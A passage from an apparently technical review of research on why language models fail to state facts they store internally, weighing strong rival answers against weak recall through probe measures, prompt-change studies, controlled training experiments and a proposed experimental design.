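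The stricter figure of 7.2% also requires the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. This condition should exclude almost nothing, because an answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 questions:

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

Yet it excludes a fifth of the cases. This may be because the probability calculation covers the answer's words but not the token that ends it, so a short name's probability could include that of every longer name that begins with it. Either way, 7.2% is the safer estimate.

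The study does not break down the wrong answers in these cases. The Volvo B58 question had one dominant rival, BMW, with a probability of 0.76, but it isn't one of these cases because the model sampled "Volvo", which counts as correct.

The absence of the right answer also doesn't show whether one strong rival or many weak ones displaced it. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples probably has a probability below about 0.3%. One rival with nearly all the probability could push it that low, and so could a thousand equally likely names. Spouse questions had roughly 200 distinct candidates each, which suggests considerable scatter, but a single name could still have appeared about 800 times and every other name once. Gekhman and colleagues could answer this from the samples they already have by counting how often the most common wrong answer appears in the 7.2% of cases.

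Their main measure, K, does offer a clue, because one rival can hardly affect it. If a question has one right answer and 200 wrong ones, and the right answer loses only to its strongest rival, then

$$K = \frac{199}{200} = 0.995 \qquad K^* = 0$$

Suppose the best external score had an average K of 0.5. A relative gap of 40% would then be 20 points of K, so the probe would rank the right answer above 40 more of the 200 wrong answers, on average, than the external score does. A single rival with six wordings would account for only three of those points. The average gap in K must therefore come mainly from comparisons with many wrong answers.

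This doesn't show that many weak rivals displaced the right answer when the model answered. Most of the 200 candidates rarely appeared in the samples, and P(True) scores each one separately, so one candidate's score doesn't lower another's. K\* and the accuracy of the top choice are better measures for detecting a single strong rival.

Gemma has the widest gap in K, but adding the missing right answers raised the accuracy of its probe's top choice by only four points, compared with 12 in Mistral and nine in Llama. Gemma's probe often ranks the right answer above many more wrong ones than the outputs do, but still ranks at least one wrong answer higher.

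### Known answers lost after a change of prompt

Another way to look for strong rivals is to start with facts the model can state, then see which wrong answers replace them. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as known if the model's greedy answer and five sampled answers all matched the database. They then put extra text before the question and checked whether the greedy answer became wrong.

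They used two such texts. In one, a child politely asks for help with a school project. The other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, who face a hard test that they only need to pass. Bob, the weaker student, will answer the questions. They also discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because the answer might have been a variant of the right one or no answer at all.

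The study measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers have the same meaning. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in samples of equal size.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold. A single strong rival should produce confident errors like these, since one answer has most of the probability. The remaining 60% to 90% are harder to interpret because the right and wrong answers may have been nearly tied, or the probability may have been spread over many names. First-token probability can also mislead when the right and wrong answers begin the same way.

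Instruction tuning increased confidence in errors. About a fifth of the untuned Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 with the child's text, while about a fifth of the tuned model's errors reached 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, so greater size didn't remove the problem.

In every comparison, confident errors also recurred on the same facts more often than chance would predict. Of the facts on which a model made a confident error with at least one of the two texts, it did so with both in 7% to 36% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 2% to 13%. Some known facts are therefore especially vulnerable to a confident wrong answer. Finding the same wrong answer both times would be better evidence of a fixed rival.

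### How far the prompts caused the errors

The Alice and Bob story might simply encourage a model to give wrong answers. A follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), compared it with ten realistic prompts, drawn from a larger set that human raters judged neutral. The study used the same six-answer test of knowledge with three untuned models. The table shows the percentage of known answers that each model got wrong with the realistic prompts, then with the Alice and Bob story.

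| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 / 4.2 | 7.1 / 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 / 6.2 | 10.6 / 13.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9 / 6.4 | 9.2 / 12.3 |

Neutral prompts produced at least 74% as many errors as the Alice and Bob text. Even when instructed to be accurate and truthful, models lost 4% to 5% of known answers on TriviaQA and 8% to 12% on Natural Questions. Pressure to do badly therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

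The change of prompt may still explain much of the loss. The knowledge test gave the model three example questions with answers, while the later prompts gave only one, so having fewer examples may have caused some of the losses. These percentages show how easily a new prompt can displace a known answer, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Some of the replacements resemble the consistent errors that Orgad and colleagues found. Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the original test, but named the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of errors on known facts were confident, close to the range in the earlier study.

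If strong rivals come from associations that are common in web text, models trained on similar text should get the same facts wrong. Of the facts that two models both knew and at least one got wrong, both models were wrong on only 9% to 16%. This overlap is low, but it is higher than the roughly 2% to 7% expected if the models made errors independently at the rates in the table. Something about the fact therefore makes an error more likely in more than one model, but most of these errors depend on the particular model.

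Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the model still stored the lost answers. They averaged its internal activity separately for right and wrong answers, then added a multiple of the difference to 48 of its attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) as it answered. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on facts for which all six original answers were wrong.

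They take this as evidence that the two groups differ in what the model has stored. The difference would also be larger if the right answers to known questions scored only slightly below the wrong ones, so that a small increase was enough to put them ahead.

These experiments are good evidence that a wrong answer can displace a fact the model has stored securely, which weak recall alone can't explain. But the model stated every one of these facts when asked in a different way, so they aren't examples of knowledge that only a probe can find.

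### Question difficulty

Difficulty doesn't determine whether a known answer loses to one strong rival or many weak ones. Mistral gave the right answer once in 30 samples to both the question about the Welsh town and the one about *The Kill List*. They were equally difficult by that measure, but one had a single strong rival and the other had 21 wrong names.

The difficulty of a question affects how large the gap between what a model knows and what it states can be. Orgad and colleagues found that the probe helped little on questions the model usually answered correctly and much more on those it sometimes answered correctly. But their method can't detect known answers that never appear in the sample. Gekhman and colleagues found cases in which the model ranked a right answer first internally but never produced it in 1,000 samples, which shows that models also know the answers to some of the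 hardest questions without stating them.

The two datasets in *HACK* allow a rough comparison between easier and harder questions. The three models gave six right answers out of six for 65% to 67% of TriviaQA questions, but for only 31% to 35% of Natural Questions. The realistic prompts then caused them to lose about twice as large a share of known answers on the harder set. As a share of all questions, however, the losses were about the same:

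$$\text{Llama, TriviaQA: } 0.660 \times 0.0521 \approx 3.4\%$$

$$\text{Llama, Natural Questions: } 0.308 \times 0.1059 \approx 3.3\%$$

The results for Gemma and Mistral are similar. Lost answers also make up a smaller proportion of failures on the harder set, because many more of its failures are on questions the models never answered correctly. With those questions included, lost answers account for 8% to 10% of failures on TriviaQA and 4% to 5% on Natural Questions. Models can therefore be more likely to lose answers they know on a harder set, even though missing knowledge causes a larger share of their failures there. The datasets differ in style as well as difficulty, so these figures don't isolate the effect of difficulty.

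### Training one association to be stronger

All these studies observe rivals that a model already has. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (September 2026), Tong, Bai and colleagues instead created rivals by controlling part of a model's training. They build on the work of Hu and colleagues and keep the earlier account of competing associations, which they call keys.

They first tested how individual words influenced the model's answers to the questions about pairs of scientists. For instance, they replaced the internal representation of an award's name with an average one and measured how much the model's preference between the two candidates changed. The average change was 0.45 when the model had originally been wrong and 0.50 when it had been right. Strong associations are therefore normal, and they cause errors only when they favour the wrong candidate by more than the rest of the question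 favours the right one.

A rival answer may also be strong because several weaker associations from different parts of the question support it, rather than because of one very common association. The researchers removed combinations of keywords and looked for pairs whose effects pushed the model towards different candidates. They found such conflicts in 19.3% of keyword pairs in questions the model got wrong and 13.7% in those it got right.

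For the controlled experiment, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. The researchers then continued training the last four layers of three models, varying how much more often the training text linked a shared fact to one person than to the other. They expressed this imbalance as a dose from 0 to 1 and measured how far it shifted the model's preference towards the person more often linked to the fact.

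| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

These values are differences in average log-probability per token. If the logarithms are natural, the largest dose changed the candidates' relative probability per token by a factor of about 1.07 in Llama and 1.76 in Ministral. The effect had the same direction in all three models but varied greatly in size.

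This is direct evidence that relative frequency can strengthen a rival, though a shift in preference won't always change the answer. The experiment varies only how often the model sees one association compared with another, so it can't show whether the same imbalance harms a rare fact more than a common one. Because it compares output probabilities for two candidates, it also can't show whether the hidden states still rank the right answer first.

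Tong and colleagues also detect errors by measuring the effect of removing a keyword. They expect this method to work best when a misleading association causes the error, and measures of uncertainty to work best when the model's answers are unstable. Their method reached an AUC of 0.91 on questions about scientists where the model had shown it knew the relevant facts. It needs the two candidates in advance, so it would be harder to use on an open question with many possible wrong answers.

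### An experiment that would separate the accounts

To separate weak recall from crowding out, researchers would need to vary *n*, the number of training statements that give the right answer, independently of the ratio *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number that support one particular wrong answer. Some common facts would then have strong rivals, and some rare facts would have none. The overshadowing experiments by Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio but kept *n* at one.

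The facts could concern invented people, so that the model could not use anything it had already learned. For each person, the training text might include 5, 50 or 500 differently worded statements of who they married. The rival could be a business partner whom the text mentions together with the person ten times as often, which would create a strong association without making the partner a correct answer. The researchers would add unrelated text to keep the total amount of training constant, and would mix the statements throughout training so that rare facts did not appear earlier or later than common ones.

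The candidates for every question would be the right answer, the rival and nine other names that appear equally often elsewhere in the text. The names should begin with different tokens, so that a high probability for the start of one answer doesn't count in favour of another. The researchers would calculate K from the probe and from P(True), and sample each answer many times to see whether errors were repeated or scattered.

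Because K gives every wrong candidate equal weight, they should also report the comparison with the rival separately. With one right answer, one rival and nine other names,

$$K = \frac{K_{\text{rival}} + 9\,K_{\text{others}}}{10}$$

where *K*<sub>rival</sub> is the share of questions on which the right answer outranks the rival, and *K*<sub>others</sub> is its average success against the other names. A score that always puts the right answer second, behind the rival, has a K of 0.9. The average of K alone would make crowding out look like a minor problem even if the model gave the rival's name every time.

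The two accounts make different predictions for the size of the gap between the probe and P(True):

| | No strong rival | Rival ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | Weak recall: wide gap against all names. Crowding out: little or no gap. | Weak recall: the same wide gap. Crowding out: wide gap against the rival only. |
| Common fact | Both: little or no gap. | Weak recall: little or no gap. Crowding out: wide gap against the rival only. |

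Rare facts without strong rivals and common facts with strong rivals would be the most informative to test. A wide gap for the rare facts would support weak recall as the explanation, especially if the model's errors were scattered. If the gap were wide for the common facts and the model kept naming the business partner, that would support crowding out.

Both effects may occur, and the design would also show whether they reinforce each other. If rare facts are easier to outcompete, adding a rival should widen the gap more for rare facts than for common ones. The overshadowing law predicts that errors would increase equally for both, because it depends only on *m*/*n*.

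If the probe's K also dropped when the rival became more common, the cause would be unclear. The rival might have weakened the stored fact, or the probe might be measuring how strongly an answer is associated with the question rather than whether it is correct. To reduce the second risk, the researchers should train the probe on separate facts from every condition, including facts the model gets wrong. They should also use a test like that of Calderon and colleagues, which checks whether the model can complete the original text.

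The experiment would need a few hundred facts in each condition. Suppose the gap in K varies between facts with a standard deviation of 0.35, the same illustrative figure as in the comparison between relations. With 400 facts in each of the four conditions, the standard error for the extra harm that a rival does to rare facts would be

$$0.35 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{400}} = 0.035$$

The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about ten points of K, but could easily miss one of five.
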